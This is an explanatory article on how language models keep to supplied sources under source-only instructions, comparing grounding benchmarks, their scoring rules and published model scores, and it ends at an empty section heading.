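# How Language Models Differ in Answering Only from Given Sources, and What Instruction Following Has to Do with It

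## What it means to answer only from the sources

Language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can answer many questions from what they learned in training. But people often want an answer from specific documents. A lawyer wants to know what a particular contract provides, and a nurse wants the dose in her own hospital's guideline. So people give the model the documents with a *source-only instruction*, which tells it to answer from them and use no outside knowledge. Models follow this instruction unevenly. Some add facts from memory or contradict the documents, and some answer questions that the documents leave open.

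Suppose the organisers of an invented race give a model this notice as its only source:

> The Harrowby Marathon takes place on the first Sunday in May. The course is 40 kilometres long and starts at the town hall. Runners must be at least 18 years old. Most runners finish within five hours.

A visitor asks how long the course is, where it starts and what entry costs. The notice gives the length and the starting place but no fee. The organisers have told the model to use only the notice, point out anything missing from it, and write no more than three sentences.

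### Grounding and factuality

An answer is *grounded*, or *faithful*, when the supplied sources support every factual claim in it. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin et al., 2021) proposes a test for support. A source P supports a statement s if an ordinary reader would agree that "According to P, s". In the paper's example, a passage gives George Harrison's date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the release date of his first solo album, November 1968. The passage doesn't give his age at the release, but a reader can work out that he was 25, so that claim passes. A grounded answer can therefore paraphrase its sources and draw simple inferences from them.

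By design, the test does not settle whether P is right; Rashkin and colleagues treat the quality of a source as a separate matter. *Factuality* is agreement with the world, whatever the supplied sources state. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a set of model-written summaries with error labels from human experts, illustrates the difference between factuality and grounding with a passage stating that water has a smell. Given this passage, the answer "water is odorless" is true but ungrounded, while "water has a smell" is grounded but false. Bao and colleagues note that researchers call both kinds of failure "hallucination". In work on grounding, a *hallucination rate* is the share of answers marked as ungrounded, but benchmarks differ in exactly what they count.

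A model can be good at answering from a supplied document and poor at recalling facts without one, or the reverse. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested the same models on both. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 69.9% on grounding in the document and 30.7% on recall, while OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2% and 57.1%. Someone who chose between these two by their general knowledge would pick o3, the weaker one for work with documents.

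### Where the outside facts come from

A model's *stored knowledge* is what it can state without any source. Papers call it parametric knowledge, after the parameters, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. The model acquires it in the first stage of training, by learning to predict what comes next in huge amounts of text. *GroUSE* (2024), a benchmark of how well evaluators grade answers based on documents, gives a common reason not to rely on stored knowledge: it is static and can go out of date.

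Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* that the first pass of training favours plausible text, which does not necessarily keep to a document. *Post-training*, which comes next, uses examples, preferences or rewards to teach the model to follow instructions. It can also improve factuality, though Jacovi and colleagues warn that this may reduce creativity somewhat. *Reasoning models* have had an additional kind of post-training that teaches them to write out their working at length before they answer.

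Documents often reach a model through *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG). As Aalto University's *Reference texts and retrieval augmented generation* describes it, the system searches a collection for passages relevant to a user's question, by keywords, similarity of meaning, or both. It then adds them to the prompt, and the model answers from the question and the passages together. A bad answer may therefore come from the search or from the model. *MAM-AI* (2026), a paper on a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, tested the model separately from the search by giving it the correct guideline passages for 2,989 questions, so any remaining errors were failures of grounding.

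Most tests involve too many answers to read by hand, so they rely on a *judge model*, a language model or trained classifier that decides whether an answer is grounded. The judge prompt in *Play Favorites* (2025) defines an answer as unfaithful if it clearly contradicts the context, or if the task implies that the answer must be based on the context and it isn't. Otherwise, the answering model may use its own knowledge. An added fact that would normally be acceptable can therefore count as a fault when the model has been told to use only the sources.

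### Five demands in one instruction

One of the real instructions that Jacovi and colleagues print begins: "Answer the question using only the information provided in the context." That looks like one rule. In use, a source-only instruction usually carries five demands, some of them unspoken:

1. State only what the sources support.
2. Follow the sources where they conflict with memory.
3. Say so when the answer is missing.
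4. Still answer the request in full.
5. Keep to the stated format.

An instruction to answer only from given sources first has to define how much inference counts as "support", and many leave this vague. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns that a bare "do not infer" is too broad, because the model may then fail at basic arithmetic or at combining facts from different parts of a document. It recommends telling the model to calculate and deduce strictly from the text. Yet a sample instruction later in the guide includes "Do not assume or infer from the provided facts", so anyone who copies it runs into the same problem. The prompt in *RefusalBench* (2025) is clearer because it lets the model use common-sense inference and basic mathematics, but only on information in the passages.

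Following the sources over memory matters when the two disagree. The standard marathon length, 42.195 kilometres, appears many times in any model's training data. The Harrowby course is 40 kilometres, and a visitor planning a run needs that figure. *GroUSE* requires the model to keep to the documents even when they contradict what it has learned. Google Cloud acknowledges that this can fail, and that a model given a premise such as crabs being fictional may revert to its training data. The drawback of keeping to the sources is that if the 40 is a misprint, a faithful model will repeat it. Under a source-only instruction, whoever chose the sources is therefore responsible for whether the answer is true.

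*Abstention* means saying that the sources lack the answer instead of giving one. It can apply to part of a question, as with the Harrowby fee. Mohammadi (2026) accepts either silence on the missing part or an open "I don't know" in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, a pilot study of questions that the material only partly covers. He does not accept a hedge followed by a claim, such as "I don't know, but it usually depends on X". The Harrowby organisers asked for more than silence, because a visitor who reads nothing about a fee may conclude that entry is free.

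A model could meet all the requirements so far by writing almost nothing, so it must also answer the request fully. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter. The model replies that the company faced challenges that affected its revenue. The report supports this reply, but the user learns none of the reasons from it. Their benchmark disqualifies such replies with an *eligibility* check, which tests whether the answer addresses the request.

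Formatting instructions can conflict with grounding. Another of their prompts is to list the famous economists a document mentions, in headed sections with exactly three bullet points each. If the document contains only one fact about an economist, the model must either break the format or add two facts that aren't in the document.

### Five answers to one question

Here are five answers a model might give to the visitor.

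| Answer | Classification | Demands it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A. "The course is 40 kilometres long and starts at the town hall. The notice does not give the entry fee." | Fully grounded | None |
| B. "The course is 40 kilometres long, about two kilometres shorter than a standard marathon, and starts at the town hall. The notice does not give the entry fee." | Benign addition | State only what the sources support |
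| C. "The course is 42.195 kilometres long and starts at the town hall. The notice does not give the entry fee." | Contradicted claim | Follow the sources over memory; state only what they support |
| D. "The course is many kilometres long and starts in the town." | Evasive but grounded | Answer in full; say what is missing |
| E. "The course is 40 kilometres long and starts at the town hall. Entry costs £45." | Answer to a question the source does not cover | Say what is missing; state only what the sources support |

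All five keep to the three-sentence limit, so they would all pass a test of *instruction following* (whether a model does what the prompt asks) if it checked only length.

The fee in answer E is an *unsupported claim*: the source neither states nor implies it. Answer B also contains an unsupported claim, but the claim is true, which makes it a *benign addition*. The length in answer C is a *contradicted claim* because the source shows it to be false. Answer D makes no claim that lacks support. *MAM-AI* likewise counts omission and refusal as unhelpful but not unfaithful.

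*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) defines these distinctions logically, where D is the document, E is knowledge of the world and s is a sentence in the answer. The document supports s if D implies s, explicitly when D contains an equivalent statement and implicitly when it does not. The document contradicts s if D implies the negation of s. The sentence depends on outside knowledge if D and E together imply s but D alone does not, as with answer B's comparison with a standard marathon. A sentence that fits none of these descriptions is a fabrication, like the £45. The scheme assumes that D and E never conflict, so it does not cover the passage about water.

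Sentences that rely on outside knowledge can be harder to spot than the one in the marathon example. One document in the study reports that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket in 1986, and a model's summary states that he won the Masters Tournament six times. A reader who follows golf would take this as a paraphrase, but the document doesn't state that the jacket goes to the winner of the Masters. Ding and colleagues labelled 2,044 sentences and found that about 9% were of this kind and about 15% were clearly unfaithful, so a score can change considerably depending on how a judge treats the first group.

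A change in the strength of a claim is even easier to miss. According to the notice, most runners finish within five hours. An answer that drops "most" makes an unsupported claim, even though its words come from the source. Mohammadi counts this as a fault, and found that most of the failures that remained after models were given a source-only instruction were of this type. In one case, the source stated that most programmes require a test score of 6.5, and the model answered that the required score is 6.5.

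Researchers have disagreed for years about whether to accept true additions that aren't in the source. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, argued for accepting them when they improve a summary. But when annotators checked summaries of 500 BBC articles by the models of that time, over 90% of the additions from outside the article were wrong. Mohammadi counts an added claim against an answer even when it is true. His rule is right under a source-only instruction, because a reader with only the notice cannot tell answer B's true addition from answer E's invented fee.

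The choice can also change how models rank. On the deliberately difficult summaries in *FaithBench*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for third among ten models when Bao and colleagues counted only harmful errors, but fell to seventh when they also counted doubtful cases and benign additions.

### How one score hides different faults

A common way to score grounding is *precision*, the share of an answer's claims that the source supports. The remarks about the missing fee are not claims about the race, so they are not counted here. Answer D makes two claims, both supported, so its precision is 1. Answer B makes three, two of them supported, so its precision is 0.67. On precision alone, D scores higher than B, even though B is useful and D is not.

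*Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) adds *recall*, the share of the relevant facts that the answer states correctly, and combines it with precision as F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The notice contains two facts the visitor asked for. Answer D states neither, so its recall and F1 are both 0. Answer B states both and has an F1 of 0.8. This improves on precision alone, but answer E also scores 0.8, even though it contains an invented price.

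Santillana tested six models on explaining Formula 1 race strategy from timing data, a task for which a program could list every relevant fact. In Portuguese, grok-4.3 had the highest precision, 0.89, but covered only 46% of the relevant facts and had the lowest F1 score. In English, where a platform's content filter had removed some of its cases, it covered 84% and had the highest F1 score. Its precision was nearly the same in both languages, so the difference in coverage could not be seen from precision alone.

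Abstention produces the same problem. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked models each question twice, once with a passage that contained the answer and once with the key information altered so that the passage no longer supported an answer. A model succeeded if it answered the first time and abstained the second. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct succeeded on 41.7% of questions, and Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning switched on, succeeded on 40.9%. Olmo's failures were mostly unnecessary abstentions. It abstained 48% of the time when the passage contained the answer, and answered 12% of the time when the passage didn't support one. Qwen abstained unnecessarily only 4% of the time but answered without evidence 56% of the time. At a help desk, Olmo would turn away many people whose questions the notices answer, while Qwen would quote entry fees that no notice contains.

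For this reason, some tests score the demands separately. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) reports results on a benchmark for judge models with separate scores for refusal, faithfulness, completeness and conciseness. Many of the judges preferred shorter answers, so they did well on conciseness and much worse on completeness. They also often preferred an attempted answer to an abstention when the context was insufficient. Such a judge would rate answer E above answer A.

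## How the main benchmarks test and score grounding

Grounding benchmarks give every model the same documents and the same instruction, and a judge model marks each answer as a pass or a fail. They differ in what the model has to write and in how they score an answer that is evasive, refuses the task or adds true information from outside the documents. As a result, a model can rank high on one benchmark and low on another even if it behaves the same way on both.

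### FACTS Grounding

The benchmark in Google DeepMind's *FACTS Grounding* (2024) has 1,719 prompts, which hired annotators wrote by hand. Each prompt combines a document from the web, a user's request about it, and a system instruction (a standing instruction separate from the request) to use only the document. In one prompt, the document is a study of pregnancies in women over 40, and the user asks for a summary of the outcomes for three kinds of complications.

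Documents are up to 32,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models read), or roughly 20,000 words. The mean is about 2,500 tokens, perhaps 1,600 words, so the overall score mostly reflects short documents. Medical texts make up 29% of the set, legal texts 22%, and texts from technology, finance and retail the rest. About three in five requests ask the model to find facts, or to find and summarise them.

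Jacovi and colleagues left out requests that need creativity, expert knowledge, mathematics or complex reasoning, as well as questions about an author's tone or intent. They checked every prompt by hand and discarded those that broke these rules. When a model fails on the remaining prompts, the cause is more likely to be poor grounding than poor understanding. But a good score is weak evidence of how a model will do on harder work, such as calculating a debt ratio from an annual report.

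The documents come from the web, so models may have seen some of them in training. Jacovi and colleagues reply that the requests are new, and that the benchmark tests whether a model keeps to a document rather than whether it already knows it. That is fair, but a model may still do better with a familiar document than with a company's unpublished files. Google DeepMind published 860 of the prompts and kept 859 private to stop developers from training on the whole test. The leaderboard score is the average of a model's scores on the two sets.

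Marking has two parts. For grounding, three judge models (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) each read the request, the document and the answer. Jacovi and colleagues tried seven judge prompts and kept the best one for each judge. The prompt they chose for Gemini and GPT-4o tells the judge to split the answer into sentences and label each one. Their example is a document stating only that apples are red fruits and bananas are yellow fruits:

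| Sentence in the answer | Label |
|---|---|
| "Apples are red." | Supported |
| "Bananas are green." | Contradictory |
| "Bananas are cheaper than apples." | Unsupported |
| "Enjoy your fruit!" | Needs no support |

The prompt requires the judge to be very strict and to use world knowledge only where it is "truly trivial". An answer of any length fails if it contains a single unsupported or contradicted claim.

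For the other part, eligibility, the same three models compare the answer with a baseline answer, list the instructions in the user's request, and rate the answer as having no, minor or major issues in following them. An answer is ineligible only if all three judges find major issues. Jacovi and colleagues chose this lenient rule to keep the focus on grounding and remove only the worst answers. They also found that the judges did better when they saw the user's request without the rest of the prompt. As a result, the check probably misses formatting rules in the system instruction. If that instruction asked for exactly three bullet points per section, an answer with five could still be eligible.

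An ineligible answer counts as inaccurate, even if every word of it is grounded. For N prompts, the score is

score = (1 / 3N) × Σ eᵢ (gᵢ₁ + gᵢ₂ + gᵢ₃)

where eᵢ is 1 if answer i is eligible and 0 if not, and gᵢ₁, gᵢ₂ and gᵢ₃ are 1 for each judge that finds the answer fully grounded. The judges do not vote on grounding. If two of the three accept an eligible answer, it earns two-thirds of a point. In the first published results, the eligibility rule lowered models' average scores by between 0.4 and 2.9 points, which was enough to swap the top two.

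For version 2, Cheng and colleagues kept the prompts and the basic scoring method but replaced the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 and slightly modified the judge prompt. They chose this combination by comparing various judges' verdicts with human ratings on 320 examples. Scores from the two versions aren't directly comparable, so a FACTS Grounding score in a company's announcement is hard to interpret without knowing which version it comes from.

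### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara, a company that sells tools for RAG, has run a public hallucination leaderboard since 2023. It tests only summarising. The original set had 1,000 articles, most of them short, and over time the better models all came to have similar high scores. Vectara therefore built a new set of 7,731 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, in ten fields that include law, medicine and sport. About half are simple, such as a news feature on panic attacks. The rest are complex, such as a page from a technical manual on how a chip's pins set its boot order. Vectara keeps the articles private, which makes it harder to train a model on them but prevents outsiders from checking the verdicts.

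The first rule in the leaderboard's prompt begins: "Summarize using only the information in the given passage. Do not infer." It then forbids the model from using its internal knowledge. The other rules require the model to leave out preamble, keep the passage's tone, and stay within 20% of the original length. If the text is unreadable or has too little content to summarise, the model must reply with a fixed sentence saying it cannot summarise it.

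Taken literally, the ban on inferring is stricter than the usual definition of grounding, which allows simple inferences. The length limit also makes the ban hard to follow. The Harrowby notice has 37 words, so its summary can have at most seven. "Harrowby's 40-kilometre marathon is in early May" fits the limit, but "early May" is an inference from the notice's "the first Sunday in May". Summaries this short can hardly avoid such rewording. The ban may change what models write, but no scoring step directly checks whether they obeyed it.

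The score comes from a classifier called HHEM, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model. It gives each summary a number between 0 and 1, and Vectara counts anything below 0.5 as hallucinated. The published rate doesn't show how close summaries came to the cut-off or how serious their errors were. Vectara uses a commercial version of HHEM for the new leaderboard, so anyone who tries to reproduce the results with the free version is scoring with a different model.

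On this leaderboard, the hallucination rate is the share of summarised articles whose summaries fall below the cut-off. Vectara excludes refusals from this rate and reports a separate answer rate, the share of articles that the model summarised. Suppose two models are given the same 1,000 articles. Model X summarises all of them and 100 of its summaries fail, so its hallucination rate is 10%. Model Y refuses to summarise the 100 hardest articles and fails on 60 of the other 900, so its hallucination rate is 6.7% and its answer rate is 90%. Y ranks higher on hallucination rate, but if refusals counted as failures, X would rank higher, with 900 passes to Y's 840.

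Vectara warns about this and included only models with an answer rate of at least 95% in its chart of the top 25. That helps, but a model could still refuse 5% of the articles, which is more than the chart's lowest hallucination rate of 3.3%.

The leaderboard has no eligibility check, so a vague summary can pass as long as the model doesn't refuse. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that a model can also technically avoid hallucinating by repeating sentences from the article. Under the 20% limit, the model is not supposed to copy the whole article, but it could copy the opening paragraph. Vectara also publishes the average length of each model's summaries, which may reveal a model that writes very little.

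### FaithJudge

A classifier like HHEM judges each summary without guidance about the particular article. FaithJudge, which Tamber and colleagues developed at Vectara and the University of Waterloo, provides this guidance by using sources for which human annotators have already marked the errors in several models' answers. When a new model answers from one of these sources, the judge, OpenAI's o3-mini at its high reasoning setting, receives the earlier answers and the annotators' notes, then labels the new answer consistent or hallucinated. The notes for summaries in *FaithBench*, for example, identify the words at fault and the relevant part of the source, and classify the error as unwanted, benign or questionable.

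One of their examples is a news report about an explosion at a chemical plant in Zhangzhou, China. The report calls the plant's product, paraxylene, "reportedly carcinogenic", but a summary by the model Grok-3 called it carcinogenic. The summary also said that an earlier explosion caused no casualties, when the report said only that there were "no reports of casualties", and that the plant had moved from Xiamen, when it had only been planned for Xiamen. FaithJudge marked the summary as inconsistent on all three points. Tamber and colleagues call the first one a critical error because, as far as they know, there isn't enough evidence that paraxylene causes cancer.

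The test has 511 items of three kinds:

- **Summaries:** 72 articles from *FaithBench* and 150 from RAGTruth, an older collection of annotated answers.
- **Question answering:** 139 questions with passages, also from RAGTruth.
- **Data-to-text:** 150 sets of structured data about businesses on the review site Yelp, from which the model writes an overview of each business.

The sources in FaithJudge are harder than a random sample. Automatic detectors often disagreed on the *FaithBench* articles, and Tamber and colleagues dropped any RAGTruth source on which none of the earlier models had hallucinated. A FaithJudge result is therefore useful for comparing models, but it doesn't estimate how often a model will hallucinate on everyday documents.

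Here the hallucination rate is the number of hallucinated or invalid answers divided by 511. An answer is invalid if, for example, it fails to summarise the article in any meaningful way, so evasive answers like this raise a model's rate. The overall rate combines very different tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on 18 of the 72 *FaithBench* articles but on only 1 of the 139 questions, so its overall rate of 7.6% doesn't reflect its performance on either task. For someone choosing a model to answer questions, the results for that task are a better guide.

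FaithJudge's main practical limit is that it needs human annotations for every source. An organisation can't apply it to its own documents until people have marked errors in several answers based on each document.

### GaRAGe

In a RAG system, the search usually returns some useful passages and others that are out of date or irrelevant. *GaRAGe* (Sorodoc, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built at Amazon, tests how models handle this mixture. It has 2,366 questions and 35,351 passages, about 15 for each question. Most passages come from the web. The other 4,752 come from collections that stand in for private files, including emails from the energy company Enron and financial filings by US companies.

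A language model generated the questions, and professional annotators removed the unsuitable ones. The annotators then labelled every passage, and judged that 31% answered the question, 26% gave related information, about 27% were irrelevant, 8% were outdated, and 8% were of unknown age. For most questions, they also wrote a reference answer with citations. For 427 questions, they decided that the passages did not contain enough to answer, and that the right response was a *deflection*, the paper's term for abstention.

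The models get the passages and the current time, with an instruction to use only the search results, cite them, and say when the results are insufficient. GPT-4o is the only judge, and it uses adapted versions of the FACTS Grounding prompts. An answer is ineligible if GPT-4o finds a major issue in it. To pass on factuality, an answer must be eligible and the passages must support every sentence that needs support.

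Sorodoc and colleagues then add a stricter measure, *relevance-aware factuality*, which accepts support only from passages that the annotators labelled as relevant. Suppose the Harrowby organisers' search also returns last year's notice, which says the race started at the railway station. A model that sends this year's runners to the station would pass on ordinary factuality, because the notice supports its claim, but fail on the stricter measure. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 70.5% on ordinary factuality and 59.4% on the stricter measure.

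Abstention has a separate score with two parts. The first is the share of the 427 unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. The best model reached only 31%. The second is the share of the remaining questions on which the model abstains needlessly. This part is necessary because a model that always abstained would score perfectly on the first.

Another score compares the model's citations with those in the reference answer. It needs some caution, because a model loses points for citing a different but equally good passage.

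### The same answers under different rules

The table shows how each set of rules would treat some typical answers. The first two resemble Harrowby answers B, which added a true comparison with a standard marathon, and D, which was grounded but evasive.

| Answer | FACTS Grounding | Vectara's leaderboard | FaithJudge | GaRAGe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a true fact that isn't in the source | Fails, unless the judge considers the fact trivial | Fails if the classifier gives it less than 0.5 | May pass or fail | Fails, unless the judge considers the fact trivial |
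| Grounded but evasive | Fails if all judges find major issues | Can pass | Fails if the judge calls it invalid | Fails if the judge finds a major issue |
| Refuses the whole task | Fails if all judges find major issues | Left out of the hallucination rate; lowers the answer rate | Fails if the judge calls it invalid | Correct on 427 questions, a needless abstention on the rest |
| Relies on an outdated passage | Can pass | Can pass | Can pass | Can pass on factuality; fails on relevance-aware factuality |

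FaithJudge is least predictable when a summary adds true information that is not in the source. When Tamber and colleagues tested it on 84 summaries that annotators had labelled as benign, it passed 50 and failed 34. A model with a good FaithJudge score may therefore still add some facts from stored knowledge, which matters to anyone who needs a strict source-only instruction to hold.

### How answer length affects the score

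When one unsupported claim fails a whole answer, longer answers are more likely to fail. Suppose that each claim in an answer has a probability p of being supported, and that the claims are independent of one another. An answer with n claims then passes with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.98:

- an answer with 10 claims passes 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 82% of the time;
- an answer with 40 claims passes 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 45% of the time.

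Two models could be equally accurate on each claim and still have pass rates 37 points apart if one writes 10 claims and the other writes 40. To pass 82% of the time, the model that writes 40 claims would need p ≈ 0.995, or a quarter as many errors per claim as the model that writes 10.

Whole-answer scores are therefore easy to misread. If a model scores 70% on answers that contain 20 claims each, then p ≈ 0.982, which means that fewer than two claims in every hundred are unsupported, rather than 30.

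Even careful people would lose points under this rule. Sorodoc and colleagues had annotators check 300 of the human-written reference answers in GaRAGe, and 97% of the 2,340 claims had support in at least one passage. With an average of 7.8 claims per answer, only about 79% of the answers would pass if the unsupported claims were spread independently.

Errors are probably not independent, since a model that misreads a document may make several mistakes in the same answer. This clustering raises the pass rate. If 100 answers have 40 claims each, and 80 of the 4,000 claims are unsupported, the pass rate is 45% when errors are independent. If the unsupported claims fall four to an answer, only 20 answers fail and the pass rate is 80%. The formula therefore shows the direction of the effect, but it can't convert one benchmark's score into another's.

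Summary length may also partly explain why hallucination rates on Vectara's leaderboard tend to rise with article length. The prompt allows longer summaries for longer articles, and a longer summary can contain more claims, any of which could be unsupported.

The main alternative is precision, the share of claims that are supported, which LatticeFlow's *RAG Faithfulness* uses. The model that writes 10 claims and the one that writes 40 both score 98% by this measure. But one serious error barely lowers a long answer's score. An answer with 39 supported claims out of 40 scores 97.5%, even if the unsupported claim is a wrong drug dose.

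A model can also raise this score by padding its answer with facts from the source. Harrowby answer E, with its invented entry fee, scores two out of three, or 67%. If the model adds the race date, the minimum age and the usual finishing time from the notice, none of which the visitor asked for, the score rises to five out of six, or 83%. A whole-answer rule fails both versions because both include the invented fee.

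Which measure is more useful depends on how the answer will be used. If a nurse will act on it directly, the share of answers with no errors matters most. If an editor will check every line, the share of unsupported claims is a better guide to how much work is left.

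## How much models differ in grounding

On 9 December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) published scores for 15 models on version 2 of FACTS Grounding. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave an acceptable answer 74.2% of the time, and the worst, OpenAI's o4-mini, did so 29.3% of the time.

The table ranks all 15 models by grounding, with 95% margins of error. The last column shows recall, which Cheng and colleagues measured with 2,104 short questions that the models had to answer from memory. One question was who played harmonica on the theme of the American television series *The Rockford Files*.

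| Model | Grounding (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 ± 2.0 | 63.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 ± 2.1 | 30.7 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 ± 2.1 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 ± 2.1 | 76.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 ± 3.3 | 30.6 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet Thinking | 61.8 ± 2.3 | 29.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.3 ± 2.3 | 16.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 56.1 ± 2.3 | 20.4 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 54.8 ± 2.4 | 33.2 |
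| Grok 4 | 54.7 ± 2.3 | 58.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 ± 2.3 | 43.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6 ± 2.3 | 51.5 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 43.1 ± 2.3 | 15.8 |
| o3 | 36.2 ± 2.2 | 57.1 |
| o4-mini | 29.3 ± 3.0 | 20.5 |

If two models' scores each have a margin of error of 2.1 points, the difference between them has a margin of √(2.1² + 2.1²) ≈ 3.0 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are within one point of each other, so a different set of prompts could easily reorder them. The same goes for Claude 4 Sonnet, Claude 4.1 Opus and Grok 4. Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead of 4.3 points over the next model is too large for chance to explain.

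Companies and news reports often quote the overall FACTS Score instead, which averages grounding with recall, web search and questions about images. This can mislead someone choosing a model for document work. Gemini 3 Pro has the highest overall score, 68.8, but is fourth on grounding. OpenAI's o3 scores slightly higher overall than Claude 4.5 Opus, 52.0 to 51.3, but 26 points lower on grounding.

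OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released newer models since that table appeared. Doroshenko (2026) reported on 25 March in *AI Benchmark Digest*, a newsletter that tracks leaderboards, that GPT-5.2 led on grounding with 76.17%. That is two points above Gemini 2.5 Pro's December score, which is within the margin of error if GPT-5.2's margin is similar. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led on recall, with 78.93%, and on search, with 85.56%, so the model with the highest grounding score was again not the one with the highest recall score.

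Older scores look much higher because they come from the earlier judges. On what appears to be version 1 of Google DeepMind's test, a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.8% and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 85.3%. On the same prompts, their version 2 scores are 74.2% and 69.9%. Comparing one model's version 1 score with another's version 2 score could show a gap of about 15 points where none exists.

### Newer models are sometimes worse

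Two models in the December table scored lower on grounding than their older versions. Gemini 3 Pro scored 5.2 points below Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5.1 scored 19.6 points below GPT-5. Both drops are well outside the margin of error.

The Google case is the clearer of the two. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 points higher than its predecessor on recall and 20 points higher on search, but it kept less closely to a supplied document.

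GPT-5.1's fall is four times as large but harder to interpret, because the model also lost 13 points on recall and 15 on search, so the decline was not specific to grounding. Different settings may explain part of it, since Cheng and colleagues do not list how much reasoning either model did before answering.

The scores may also be biased, because GPT-5 is one of the two judges and models tend to rate their own answers higher. But each judge contributes only half of the score. If the other judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had rated the two models equally, GPT-5 would have had to pass its own answers 39 points more often than GPT-5.1's to produce the whole gap. A bias that large seems unlikely.

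Other upgrades in the table raised the score. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 7.3 points above Claude 4.1 Opus. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 5.7 points above Claude 4 Sonnet, although only the newer model is labelled "Thinking", so the comparison isn't exact. If Doroshenko's figure is right, OpenAI more than recovered its loss with GPT-5.2. A version number is therefore a poor guide to whether grounding has improved, and an organisation that upgrades a model without retesting it could lose 5 or even 20 points without noticing.

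### Small models can match large ones

Gemini 2.5 Flash scored as well on grounding as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, even though it is a smaller, cheaper model than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Judges favoring their own answers is unlikely to explain the tie with GPT-5, because Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 each judged both models' answers.

Size still seems to matter among models from the same company. The next table shows how many points lower each company's smaller model scored than its larger one. The companies don't publish these models' sizes, so the pairs are based on the models' names and places in the product range.

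| Larger and smaller model | Loss in grounding | Loss in recall |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.3 | 32.5 |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini | 11.3 | 39.8 |
| Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast | 11.6 | 42.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus and Claude 4.5 Sonnet Thinking | 0.3 | 1.6 |

In the first three pairs, the smaller model scored 4 to 12 points lower than the larger one on grounding and 32 to 43 points lower on recall. This makes sense if smaller models can store fewer facts but can still answer from a text they are given. The two Claude models hardly differ on either measure.

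The losses in recall are probably somewhat inflated. Cheng and colleagues kept only questions that five openly downloadable models had all failed to answer, and a test of such obscure facts is likely to be especially hard for small models. They also counted refusals as misses, which explains much of GPT-5 mini's low recall score. It declined 68% of the questions, and when it did answer, it was right 50% of the time, against 64% for GPT-5. Refusals explain little of Gemini 2.5 Flash's low score, because it declined only 5% of the questions and was right on 32% of the rest.

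Smaller models also came closer to the best models when they could use a search engine. GPT-5 mini scored 16.0% on the recall questions and 67.9% on a separate set written to require searching, and Grok 4 Fast scored 15.8% and 67.3%. Because the questions differ, these increases can't be attributed to search alone. But the gap between the best and worst of the 15 models was 61 points on recall and 24 on search. For a help desk that gives the model its own notices, a small model is worth trying before paying for a large one.

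### Knowing more does not make a model keep to its sources

The two columns of the December table can be compared directly with a rank correlation. This takes each model's position on grounding and its position on recall and measures how well the positions agree, from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the reverse order). With n models, and d as the difference between a model's two positions,

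ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

OpenAI's o3 ranks 14th on grounding and 4th on recall, so its difference in rank, d, is 10 and d² is 100. Over all 15 models, Σd² is 402, so ρ = 1 − 2,412 / 3,360 ≈ 0.28. Models that know more tend to be better grounded, but the tendency is weak.

The correlation is also very uncertain because it is based on only 15 models. Its approximate 95% interval runs from −0.3 to 0.7, which is consistent with no relation or a fairly strong one. Leaving out o3 alone raises the correlation to 0.41. Scoring recall only on the questions that each model chose to answer gives 0.34. The 15 models also come from just four companies, and models from the same company tend to be similar. The data therefore can't establish that grounding and stored knowledge are separate abilities in general, but they do show that recall poorly predicts how a particular model will handle documents.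 Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4.5 Opus have nearly the same recall, about half that of Grok 4, yet both are much better grounded.

FACTS Grounding may weaken the correlation because it excludes tasks that need expert knowledge, which gives a well-informed model few chances to benefit from what it knows. The correlation could be higher on a dense tax ruling or a chip manual, where background knowledge might help a model understand the text.

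In the table, models that declined a larger share of recall questions did not tend to score higher on grounding (rank correlation −0.05), although declining to guess and keeping to a document both require restraint. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 each declined 1.9% of the recall questions, but Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks first on grounding and o3 ranks second from last.

### Why another leaderboard gives a different order

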